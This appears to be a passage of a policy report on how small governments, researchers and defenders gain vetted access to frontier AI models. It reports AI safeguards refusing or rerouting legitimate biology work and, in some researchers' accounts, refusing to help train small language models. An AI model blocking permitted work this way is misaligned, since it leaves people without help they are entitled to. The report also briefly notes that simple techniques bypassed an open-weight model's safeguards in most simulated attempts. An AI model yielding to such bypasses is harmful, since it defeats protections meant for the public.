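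FedRAMP doesn't apply to counties and towns, but they have to make the same decision with fewer people. The Small Business Administration estimated that it spent about $18,000 on each service it sponsored, one of the lowest figures GAO collected. If a town's review cost that much, it would spend $360 per employee with a staff of 50, but $3.60 with a staff of 5,000. This gives small towns a reason to ban AI tools, make no decision, or copy someone else's list.

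Copying another government's approved list is the best of these options if the list is good, because one review then serves many users. But the list omits details a cautious buyer would want. A county that saw GCC High on FedRAMP's list and looked no further would have missed the warning attached to it. A federal certificate also doesn't show whether a tool suits the county's records or complies with state law.

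GovRAMP, a nonprofit formerly called StateRAMP, offers a similar security check for suppliers to state and local governments. A town that accepts its results avoids repeating the technical review. FedRAMP now accepts a GovRAMP assessment from the past 12 months as a way into Class A, so a small firm that starts by selling to cities can reuse its assessment when it approaches a federal agency. The firm still has to pay for the first assessment, and the town still needs someone to decide what staff may type into the tool.

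In India, a higher court has approved AI tools for lower courts that could not easily assess them themselves. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, a southern state, told judges and staff in its district courts to avoid cloud-based AI services unless it or the Supreme Court had approved them. From November 2025 it required trial courts to use one approved product, Adalat AI, to transcribe witness testimony. No trial judge had to assess a supplier, which matters because India's lower courts have tens of millions of pending cases. The drawback is that staff must do without AI for any task that no approved tool covers until the High Court has time to review another.

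### Buying for everyone at once

GSA also negotiates AI prices for the whole government through its OneGov agreements. The table shows the main offers on 25 November 2026, from GSA's *Buy SI*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", GSA's new term for AI.

| Offer | Price | Open to state, local and tribal governments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | 40% off usage until January 2029 | Yes |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | 50% off usage until December 2028 | Yes |
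| Google's Gemini | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 | No |
| xAI's Grok | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 | No |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency until March 2027 | No |
| USAi, GSA's shared platform | Platform fee plus usage | No |

The ChatGPT agreement has no minimum order, so a small town gets the same discount as a large department. OpenAI also waives its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). This saves a town with 20 users $3,600 a year. OpenAI puts the eligible workforce at about 23 million people. Since GSA counts roughly 3.5 million federal employees with access to AI through OneGov, most of the 23 million probably work for states, counties, cities and tribes.

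Federal agencies, meanwhile, now pay more for ChatGPT. Under the first agreement, from August 2025, each agency paid $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise. After a year in which their staff grew used to the product, agencies now pay half the normal usage rate. The $0.47 and similar offers also expire early in 2027, and Google, xAI and Perplexity may then raise their prices too. GSA describes the change as a natural step from trying AI to using it regularly. That may be true, but an agency that has built its routines around one chatbot will find it hard to refuse a higher price.

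Discounts don't give agencies staff to review AI tools. USAi comes closer to meeting that need because it gives agencies one place to try models from several companies, while GSA handles the buying and testing (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*). MeriTalk reports that more than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 60 by the end of the year. Small hospitals need similar shared testing.

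USAi has two weaknesses as a remedy for the gap. First, GSA launched it as a free service but now charges for it. The price list doesn't give the size of the platform fee, but if every agency pays the same amount, the fee is one more fixed cost for small agencies. Second, only federal agencies can join, so a county with no security staff gets the discount on ChatGPT but none of the testing.

OneGov probably strengthens the largest suppliers. The five companies in the table already had the money and staff to deal with the federal government. GSA signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business in October 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*), 14 months after the first OpenAI agreement. The Maryland firm's name, (US)AI, is unrelated to GSA's platform. A GSA official told Nextgov/FCW that the agreements serve mainly to "focus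 attention" on some options for agencies to consider, which benefits the listed suppliers.

Hardly any small firm could train a model to rival GPT-6 or Claude, so agencies would buy general chatbots from large companies even without FedRAMP. Small firms that make specialised tools, such as software for processing benefit claims, do lose out, because they have to pay for certification and then persuade an agency to buy from them when it can get a general chatbot for under a dollar a year.

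GSA could help small buyers without favouring any supplier by publishing the results of its USAi tests. A county could then compare tools without joining the platform or hiring an analyst. The results would be only a partial guide, because federal tasks differ from a county's. GSA would also have to test small suppliers' products as well as the well-known ones.

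## Institutional approval and identity checks for researchers

A university scientist who wants to use the strongest AI models often needs permission from both the AI company and the university, which don't coordinate. The company decides who may have access, and the university decides whether its staff may use that access for research. A laboratory can pass the company's checks and receive free accounts but still lack the university's permission to log in.

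### Why general users get less help with biology

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, sent almost all biology questions to a less capable Opus model instead. AI researchers objected as soon as they learned of the rerouting, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

Anthropic gives its reasons in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5 beats experts at some complex biological tasks and could give someone building a weapon abilities they couldn't find elsewhere. Harmful and useful requests also look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. US intelligence agencies think several states probably run offensive biological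 and chemical weapons programmes, whose staff could pass off their questions as ordinary research.

The best argument for identity checks is that the same question can be useful from one person and dangerous from another, and a filter that processes only the question can't distinguish between the two people. Without identity checks, a company has to block the question for everyone or for no one.

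The size of the risk is much harder to establish, because the probabilities involved are too small to measure directly. Suppose a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. If unrestricted access gave each user a one-in-100-million chance per year of causing one, the expected harm would be $100,000 per user per year, far more than most users would gain. If the chance were one in 10 billion, the expected harm would be $1,000, and excluding a biologist who gains $1,500 a year from access would do more harm than good.

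Anthropic and OpenAI both confirm that their safeguards block legitimate work. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut the number of rerouted biology requests by about 85%. This mostly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework. Fable still rerouted virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Neither company says how many legitimate requests it turns down.

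Test scores give a rough idea of what researchers lose without approval. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted organisations may use Mythos. On a test of multi-step scientific research, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the safeguards barely affect scientists in general. Opus 5.5 scored 58.7% on the same test, so a biologist whose questions all go to an Opus model loses about 17 points if biology tasks are typical of the test. The loss may be much smaller for some work. On designing proteins that bind to a target, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards removed, against 85.1% for Mythos.

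### Who qualifies for verified access

Both companies restore the blocked abilities for users they have vetted. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted users access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. The company built the programme with the US government, and in September 2026 it offered the new Mythos model only to US organisations, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Approval lasts a year, or about six months for high-risk work.

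OpenAI has a scheme called Trusted Access for Biology Research for its general models, and a separate one for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for the life sciences.

| Scheme | What approval unlocks | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards | Life science professionals; for Mythos, through a vetted organisation |
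| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | General models for biology research | Organisations with a biology research purpose |
| GPT-Rosalind, institutional route (OpenAI) | Specialised models, in two tiers | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement |
| Rosalind Academic Plan (OpenAI) | Specialised models in the chat product, but not the API | Laboratories at US universities |

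Nearly all of these schemes vet organisations, so they exclude independent researchers, however expert. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove their affiliation and their authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and the research must fit the organisation's mission. The organisation also warrants that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who watches for such misuse. It must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover certain costs if someone breaks the terms.

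A small company may apply, but these conditions are designed for a large one. A two-person firm can't divide sensitive duties between staff, and the person it names to watch for insider misuse would largely be watching themselves. The conditions are still defensible, because checking that someone works at a real laboratory doesn't show that they mean well. Colleagues and managers may notice if they don't, but a person who works alone has neither.

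The terms of access also depend on country. OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), and began charging published prices in October. An eligible university in Kenya could therefore buy access but couldn't join the academic plan, which offers free accounts to American laboratories.

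Some smaller schemes base access more on the project than on the organisation. Anthropic ran a grant programme for research on rare diseases, open until August 2026, in which applicants could request exemptions for projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers. OpenAI sponsors GPT-Rosalind access for work on biodefence and public health. Reviewing projects one at a time lets a small research group gain access on the merits of its work, but every application takes expert time, so it is hard to offer to everyone.

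Even an approved organisation may find that Anthropic's safety rules conflict with its own data rules. Anthropic keeps what Mythos users type for 30 days by default to check for misuse. A hospital laboratory that must follow a zero-retention rule can't accept this. Anthropic is introducing a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud storage, which would remove the conflict. Until that system is available, the only exception Anthropic mentions is for customers in its cybersecurity programme.

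### The authorisation gap

After a company grants a researcher access, the university decides whether they may use it. Lavinda, a chemist, calls the difference between having access and having permission to use it the authorisation gap. She collected the public terms, as of 19 September 2026, of 15 schemes that offer AI access to academic and nonprofit researchers. Ten met her criteria. AI companies ran six of these, a US public agency ran one, and universities or a consortium ran three. Each scheme was then coded on the same ten points in two separate AI-assisted passes.

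Lavinda expected to find many hidden prerequisites, steps that only the institution can take and that the eligibility rules don't mention. Both passes found just three across all ten schemes, and she reports that her hypothesis failed. The schemes gave fairly clear information about who could apply, but much less about what happened next.

| What the public terms show | Schemes out of ten |
|---|---|
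| State at least one eligibility condition | 9 |
| Admit only certain kinds of institution | 5 |
| Don't say how long access lasts | 6 |
| Report no measure of use or results | 7 |
| Don't say who is accountable for use and added participants | 5 or 7 |
| Don't establish a direct path from award to use | 8 or 9 |

Where the table gives two numbers, the two passes disagreed. They agreed fully on which schemes filter by type of institution and on how long access lasts, so those counts are reliable. On the path from award to use, they gave the same answer for only five of the ten schemes, little better than chance. That row also combines confirmed obstacles with possible and unclear ones, and only one of the 20 judgements behind it recorded a confirmed obstacle. The study therefore shows that the terms leave the path unclear, but not that universities block researchers.

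The second half of the study follows one award at a US university that Lavinda doesn't name. She led the research group and administered its 25 accounts. University policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one, and said the department responsible for vendors would review it. She asked whether supervised students could use the accounts for work on public and non-restricted information, and the system issued a ticket. Eighteen days later, nobody had approved or refused the request, asked for documents or told her who would decide. The university had still not replied when she published.

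This is one case, chosen by the person whose request had stalled, and she reported the date of the request herself. Eighteen days is also not long for a contract review, and is about 5% of the length of a one-year award. The case shows how a delay can arise, but not how common such delays are.

The University of Maryland's *Claude Team for Scientists* shows that a university can make this decision quickly. Its engineering IT department published these instructions on 1 September 2026, five days after Anthropic announced 10,000 free and discounted accounts for scientists. They explain who qualifies, which data researchers may enter and whom to email with questions. The department estimates that a group of ten would save about $2,400 a year. It already ran a Claude plan, so it had less to check. A small college that has never bought such a tool would have to do the full review even for a single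 applicant.

Universities have good reasons to review free AI tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a scheme in which the company may study how researchers use their accounts and combine that data with public data, although it doesn't train models on their conversations by default. The University of Oklahoma (2026) warns its staff not to put protected health information into the same product because it doesn't comply with HIPAA. A scientist who skipped the review might unknowingly expose patients' information.

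Lavinda wants universities to publish where to apply, who decides, what evidence they need, which data they permit, how long an answer should take and how to appeal. A university could publish most of this on one web page. She doesn't ask for automatic approval.

A slow university can even stop a scientist from applying. Applicants to Anthropic's AI for Science programme, which gives research projects free credits, must warrant that they have every consent their institution requires (Anthropic, 2026). A scientist whose university requires approval but never answers the request cannot apply without making a false promise. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a similar dependence on the institution. After OpenAI approves an institution, a verified owner or administrator of the institution's account must accept the terms, acknowledge the prices and authorise activation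 before anyone can start.

### Free accounts, credits and public computing

Several schemes try to narrow the gap between universities and rich companies by giving researchers access on terms that protect their data better than a consumer account does.

| Scheme | What it gives | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Team plan for scientists | 1 to 25 accounts for a year, free or $15 a month each | Heads of research groups at accredited universities and nonprofit institutes |
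| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | 3 free accounts for up to a year | Published faculty and postdoctoral researchers at eligible institutions in supported countries |
| AI for Science (Anthropic) | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | Researchers, whom Anthropic selects on merit after a biosecurity check |
| NAIRR Pilot | Time on computers suited to AI | Researchers, through a US public programme |

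None of the account schemes helps small companies, since Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* excludes for-profit organisations and OpenAI's scheme requires an academic post. Teaching colleges may miss out as well. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* says that the benefits of advanced AI shouldn't be concentrated in "a few companies and well-resourced labs", but at its launch in July 2026 the scheme admitted only institutions with a high level of research activity, which are the most likely to have money for AI already.

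According to the University of Oklahoma, more than 13,000 researchers applied for up to 65,000 accounts in the first wave of OpenAI's scheme. OpenAI had 10,000 accounts to give out, so it held a lottery. If every applicant wanted the maximum of five accounts, about 15% of them could win. By November OpenAI had cut the award to three accounts, which spreads the same number over more laboratories. It plans to reach 100,000 researchers through 2027.

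Applicants may also struggle to learn whether they qualify. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* says that any researcher may apply for AI for Science credits. The company's help page for the programme says that it is for researchers attached to research institutions, and gives a lower limit of $20,000. An independent scientist's decision to apply could reasonably depend on which page they read. Anthropic doesn't write to unsuccessful applicants individually, so a rejected applicant wouldn't learn whether they had been eligible.

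The biology safeguards also apply to free accounts. When Anthropic announced its 10,000 accounts, it said that biology and chemistry researchers would still be limited to Opus models for that work. A biologist may therefore need to apply separately for an account, for verification and for the university's permission.

A laboratory with time on a public computer can run an open-weight model there without buying hardware or going through an AI company. The model will be somewhat weaker, and the laboratory needs someone who can set it up. The laboratory also has to follow the computer operator's rules, and its university may want to review the arrangement too.

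The simplest way to close the authorisation gap may be for universities to award credits themselves. The University of Toronto's Claude credit award was the only scheme in Lavinda's study for which both passes found a clear path from award to use, probably because the university both awards the credits and sets the rules for using them. OpenAI offers something similar by placing free accounts in a university's own workspace, but only for universities that already have its education plan.

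### Accounts awarded and accounts used

Companies usually report how many accounts they have awarded, which doesn't show how much research those accounts made possible. In a hypothetical example, two universities each receive 100 accounts for a year. One approves them in a week and gets about 1,175 account-months of use, while the other takes four months and gets 800. The provider would report 100 scientists with access at each university.

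A group at a university that is slow to approve research could lose its discount as well as time. Anthropic may return a group to standard prices after 90 days without activity, so that discounted accounts go to active researchers. This is a sensible way to ration a limited supply, and Anthropic emails the administrator first. But a group that has waited four months for its university's approval would look the same as one that had lost interest.

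Lavinda proposes that schemes publish what share of awards reach first use, how long this takes, whether the institution has cleared the work, and whether the work is still going after a fixed period such as 90 days. They should also say who is responsible for added participants and for data. Companies can already see when an account is first used, but only recipients can tell them about clearance, which would take one survey question. If small colleges had much lower rates of first use than large universities, that would be the first direct measurement of how much the need for institutional clearance widens the gap.

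### Outside safety researchers

When outside researchers test an AI company's models for dangerous behaviour, the safeguards can hide what they are trying to measure. To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, a tester needs a version that doesn't refuse. Researchers doing other safety work need to retrain the model or examine its internal workings.

A few well-known evaluators get this kind of access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to giving evaluation teams adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has said that OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards before release.

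Less established researchers have fewer options. Anthropic reserves its non-public models for a very small number of partners who test models before release. Its AI for Science programme does not exempt researchers who try to break a model's safeguards from the company's usage policy, so the company may act against their accounts for doing this research. It says exemptions would make a free, high-volume programme unsustainable. Attackers would also have an obvious reason to request one.

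Many safety researchers use AI to write code and analyse results, like other scientists, and they argue that they should have the same models as the companies' own staff. They say that much safety work happens outside the companies, and that as AI speeds up research, outsiders with weaker models will fall further behind the people whose products they are meant to check. The added risk could be small if the group given access were small, since thousands of employees already have such access. The companies worry that each outside organisation is another place where someone could steal or misuse a model's abilities.

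Better security does not necessarily get a group access to a restricted model. Anthropic first gave its Mythos models to organisations whose software, if attacked, could harm very large numbers of people, so a small safety group would not have qualified even with excellent security. Verification schemes exist for biologists and security teams, but there seems to be none for people whose AI research the safeguards interrupt.

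Evidence of how often this happens is anecdotal and mixed. Some outside researchers said in mid-2026 that Fable had refused to help train small language models or review ordinary documents, while another used about two million tokens working on similar models and was not blocked. Complaints may understate the problem, because evaluators that depend on a company's goodwill for access have a reason not to criticise it in public.

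## Vetted access to AI models with strong hacking abilities

Anthropic started vetting users for cybersecurity work months before it did so for biology. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them with little human help. This ability can help companies repair their code, but it can also help criminals break into it. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, through a scheme it called Project Glasswing.

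Anthropic explains its reasoning in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Software contains many unnoticed flaws because few people have the skill to find them. The new models make these flaws easier to find, and other developers will soon have equally strong models, perhaps without safeguards. Defenders who get the model first can fix flaws before attackers start looking for them. This is the "differential access" described at the start of this report, with a time limit. It works only if the fixes reach people's machines before other developers catch up.

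### From 50 partners to open applications

Anthropic widened access in steps during 2026.

| Date | What changed | Who gained access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Project Glasswing starts with Mythos Preview | 11 outside organisations that Anthropic named, and over 40 others that maintain critical software |
| 2 June | Glasswing expands | About 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 replaces the Preview | Existing partners |
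| 21 August | Mythos 5 scans customers' code for flaws | Enterprise customers, who see the findings but can't prompt the model |
| September | Mythos 5.1 comes out through verification programmes | Vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences |
| 6 October | The Cyber Verification Program splits into three tiers | Organisations, and individuals in the lowest tier |

The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic predicts there that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need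 such tools. Even if that means only 200,000, the partners in June made up one in a thousand.

Since 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, outsiders have lacked certain abilities and not the whole model. (Three days later Anthropic switched both off for everyone in response to a White House order on foreign users, which the next section covers.)

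The tiers that apply in December 2026 differ in what they unlock and who can enter.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Everyday defence, such as responding to break-ins and confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
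| Plan needed | Any paid plan | Enterprise or API | Enterprise or API |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Anthropic moved the existing Glasswing partners into Specialized Access without requiring reapproval for current models. New applicants for that tier go through an in-depth review that Anthropic conducts with the US government, so the organisations Anthropic picked in April still have an advantage over equally qualified ones it did not pick.

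### What a small applicant has to show

Anthropic checks lone researchers lightly, asking for photo ID, a description of the work and sometimes a live selfie. AppSec Santa (2026), an application security site, reports that Anthropic approved one researcher under an earlier version of the programme on the same day that Claude blocked his work.

Access is also fairly cheap. The programme was free when Anthropic described it in July, though subscribers to the cheapest eligible plan now pay extra to use Mythos. The model's price has fallen from $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview to $10 and $50 for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models.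 At twice the Opus price per token, a Mythos run of that size would cost about $170. Running the model continuously over a large network would cost far more, but a small firm could afford an occasional test.

The higher tiers are harder for small firms to enter. A security testing company can qualify for Red Team Access with a single proof, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a report, contract or client reference from the past year. So a one-person firm can qualify only with an accreditation or similar proof. Every Red Team applicant must also pay the fixed costs of running background checks, owning the devices it uses and controlling outgoing network traffic.

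A less obvious restriction, on client work, may affect more people. By default, approval covers only work on the holder's own systems and independent searches for security flaws. Using the model for clients requires separate approval for each service, which takes about a week and needs a company officer's sign-off. A small clinic rarely has security staff and would hire a consultant instead, so its access depends on whether the consultant has formed a company and applied a second time to cover client work.

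From 15 December, Defense Access will also require logins that resist phishing, and it will no longer accept long-lived API keys, the passwords that programs use to call the model. This is reasonable because a stolen key would let a criminal use the model without being vetted. But a small team with scripts that rely on such keys will have to rewrite those scripts.

A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. The programme's published rules describe no appeal, so the second application goes to the company that refused the first. Applicants refused a higher tier still get a lower one if they qualify. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

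### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI let individuals use its specialised hacking models months before Anthropic did. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published nine days after the Glasswing launch, says that these abilities should reach defenders broadly but that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme verifies independent professionals as well as companies. At the end of April, OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for security work, to defenders it had verified.

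Anthropic's verification programme also accepted individuals in its early months, but it loosened safeguards only on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models, so independent researchers had to wait until the autumn for Mythos. OpenAI offered verified defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions, and by late June its GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A researcher whom Anthropic excluded could therefore get a comparable model by passing OpenAI's check. Competition between the two companies probably helped independent researchers more in those months than any fairness rule did.

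The organisations that OpenAI named at the launch were as large as Anthropic's. Eight of the 17 are big banks or asset managers, and five, including Cisco and NVIDIA, were also in the first Glasswing group. OpenAI offered $10 million in credits, a tenth of Anthropic's commitment, and wanted recipients with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws. That is a sensible way to choose teams that will use the credits well, but it favours those that already have resources. OpenAI's more recent Daybreak scheme reserves its upper tier for approved businesses, so the two companies' policies on top-tier access now look alike.

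### How the protection reaches everyone else

An organisation doesn't need access to benefit from these programmes. Most of the software it runs comes from somebody else, and when that supplier or project fixes a flaw, a village clinic that installs the update gets the same protection as Microsoft. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a free encryption library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

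The programme does not fix flaws in the clinic's own systems. In an invented example, every organisation starts with 20 serious flaws, 15 in shared software and 5 in its own website, settings and old machines. The programme fixes 10 of the 15 shared flaws. An organisation with access also uses the model to find and fix 4 of the 5 flaws in its own systems.

| Organisation | Flaws before | Flaws after |
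|---|---|---|
| Has access and installs every update | 20 | 6 |
| No access, installs every update | 20 | 10 |
| No access, installs half the updates | 20 | 15 |

Everyone has fewer flaws than before, but a gap has opened between organisations, and more of it comes from slow updating than from lack of access. The slow organisation may be in more danger than the table suggests, because five of its 15 flaws now have published fixes that it hasn't installed, and attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

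Organisations often update slowly for practical reasons rather than out of carelessness. Hospitals and utilities need systems that run all day, and installing every fix would disrupt them, as Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a policy memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

An organisation without vetted access can still use public models to check its own code. Anthropic lets anyone look for flaws in code they own, and in September it loosened its general safeguards, so some users could see about 60% fewer interruptions to cybersecurity work, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Being able to check code helps a small software company much more than a clinic, which has little code of its own. The clinic's weak points are more likely to be a badly configured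 server or a forgotten account. Testing these requires imitating an attacker, which the safeguards may block.

Outsiders also learn about flaws later than insiders do. Software companies usually keep a flaw secret for 90 days after someone discovers it, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users have time to update. Until then, outsiders who run the software can't take precautions against the flaw. When Glasswing began, the partners agreed to share information and good practice with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

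In May Anthropic widened this circle by offering qualifying customers' security teams the tools that the partners had used, such as instructions for the model and a program that sorts its findings, according to an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cisco published the specification for its own system. Sharing methods is safer than sharing findings because a method doesn't reveal where a particular system is vulnerable. But customers must still qualify, and the tools are of little use to an organisation with nobody to run them.

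### How long the exclusion lasts

The exclusion lasts at most until someone releases an equally capable model that anyone can download. Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity.

| Source | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests in 2025 | Several | 6 to 10 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
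| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The first and third rows come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about equal to a closed model from February. The latest estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), which combined several tests into one index.

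The real interval for Mythos Preview was about the same or shorter. The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 for download by mid-September, a little over five months after the Glasswing launch. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, that the kind of models Glasswing was preparing for "have now arrived". Simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. In June Anthropic had expected many companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and the first downloadable one was released less than four months later.

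Anthropic sells a competing product, so its judgement of a rival needs some caution. If the lag is counted from GLM-5.3's release, Lee and Barry's estimate implies that the model matches closed models from February or March, before Mythos Preview. However, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 at finding known flaws but trailed it at exploiting them. The exclusion from Mythos-level ability has therefore ended or is about to end.

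A lag in months can also mislead, because the models improve at a changing speed. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite a UK government assessment that cyber capabilities now double every four months, where they used to double every eight. If the lag is L months and the doubling time is D months, the closed models are ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D).

In 2025, a lag of 6 to 10 months and a doubling time of eight months gave an ability gap of about 1.7 to 2.4 times. A lag of 4 to 7 months and a doubling time of four months now gives a gap of 2 to 3.4 times. Open models may therefore be further behind in ability even though the lag is shorter. These figures are rough because hacking ability has no single unit, but they suggest that exclusion from the newest models is a greater disadvantage than it used to be, even if it ends sooner.

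Outsiders who wait for an open-weight model also get no head start on attackers, who can download it the same day. Price is not much of an obstacle by then. AISI estimates that tasks costing $15.17 with Opus 4.6 cost $6.12 with GLM-5.2, and that tasks costing dollars with Opus 4.5 cost a few cents with the older DeepSeek V4-Pro. An organisation that can't run such a model itself can rent it from a hosting company, if it is willing to send its code there.

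An organisation can catch up by passing a check. Otherwise it stays about half a year behind for as long as companies keep restricting their best models, because each new closed model brings a new wait. Anthropic opened Mythos-class models to individuals six months after the first partners got them, roughly when a comparable open-weight model appeared.

### What half a year buys

In theory, six and a half months gives defenders plenty of time, since it covers two full 90-day disclosure periods and Anthropic found that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Organisations with paid programmers have used the time well. The first 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual.

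The volunteers who maintain free software have found it much harder to keep up with reported flaws. According to Anthropic's public dashboard, as of 2 November 2026 the company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, which had patched 629 of them (12%). Even if all 629 patches came in the seven months since April, that is 90 a month, and at that pace the other 4,458 would take more than four years. The true picture is probably better, because some reports are recent, some describe bugs that turn out not to matter, and some projects fix flaws without announcing it. But several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they had no capacity left, and some asked it to report more slowly.

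In the three weeks after Anthropic released its code-scanning product, enterprise customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By then, open-source projects had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Access to Mythos did not cause this difference, because the enterprises were using Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to enterprises fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. A longer delay before attackers catch up would therefore do little for open-source software unless someone also pays people to write the patches.

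Anthropic donated $2.5 million to two security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. At a hypothetical $200,000 a year each, that $4 million would pay 20 engineers for one year, which is fewer than one for every 30 projects with reported flaws. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a larger fund of $35 million, but in credits for using Claude. Credits can pay for a model to draft and test patches, but not for a volunteer to take a week off work and check the results. The fund is open to organisations that help maintainers, some of which have paid staff, and it starts with a small number of larger grants.

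### Who decides which defenders count

Anthropic and OpenAI now largely choose which defenders get the best tools. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. According to the article, selective access also helps the companies make money from models they would otherwise have to hold back.

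Anthropic's main criterion is defensible, because a company that can admit only 200 organisations does the most good by choosing those whose repairs protect the most people. A clinic gains more if Microsoft is in the programme than if another clinic is. The criterion works badly for security firms. Early access to Mythos may have helped CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks improve products that compete with those of smaller firms outside the programme. Refusing the smaller firms protected nobody if they could have met the same security requirements. It is still unknown whether firms in the programme have won customers this way.

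Z.ai uses this criticism in its marketing. It presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted models and argued that developers of free software and smaller security teams should have advanced tools too, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Yet Z.ai itself first gave the model only to selected security partners in controlled environments. It seems to object only to lasting restrictions, since it accepted a short one. The difference also matters for safety, because Z.ai can't take back a downloaded copy from someone who abuses it.

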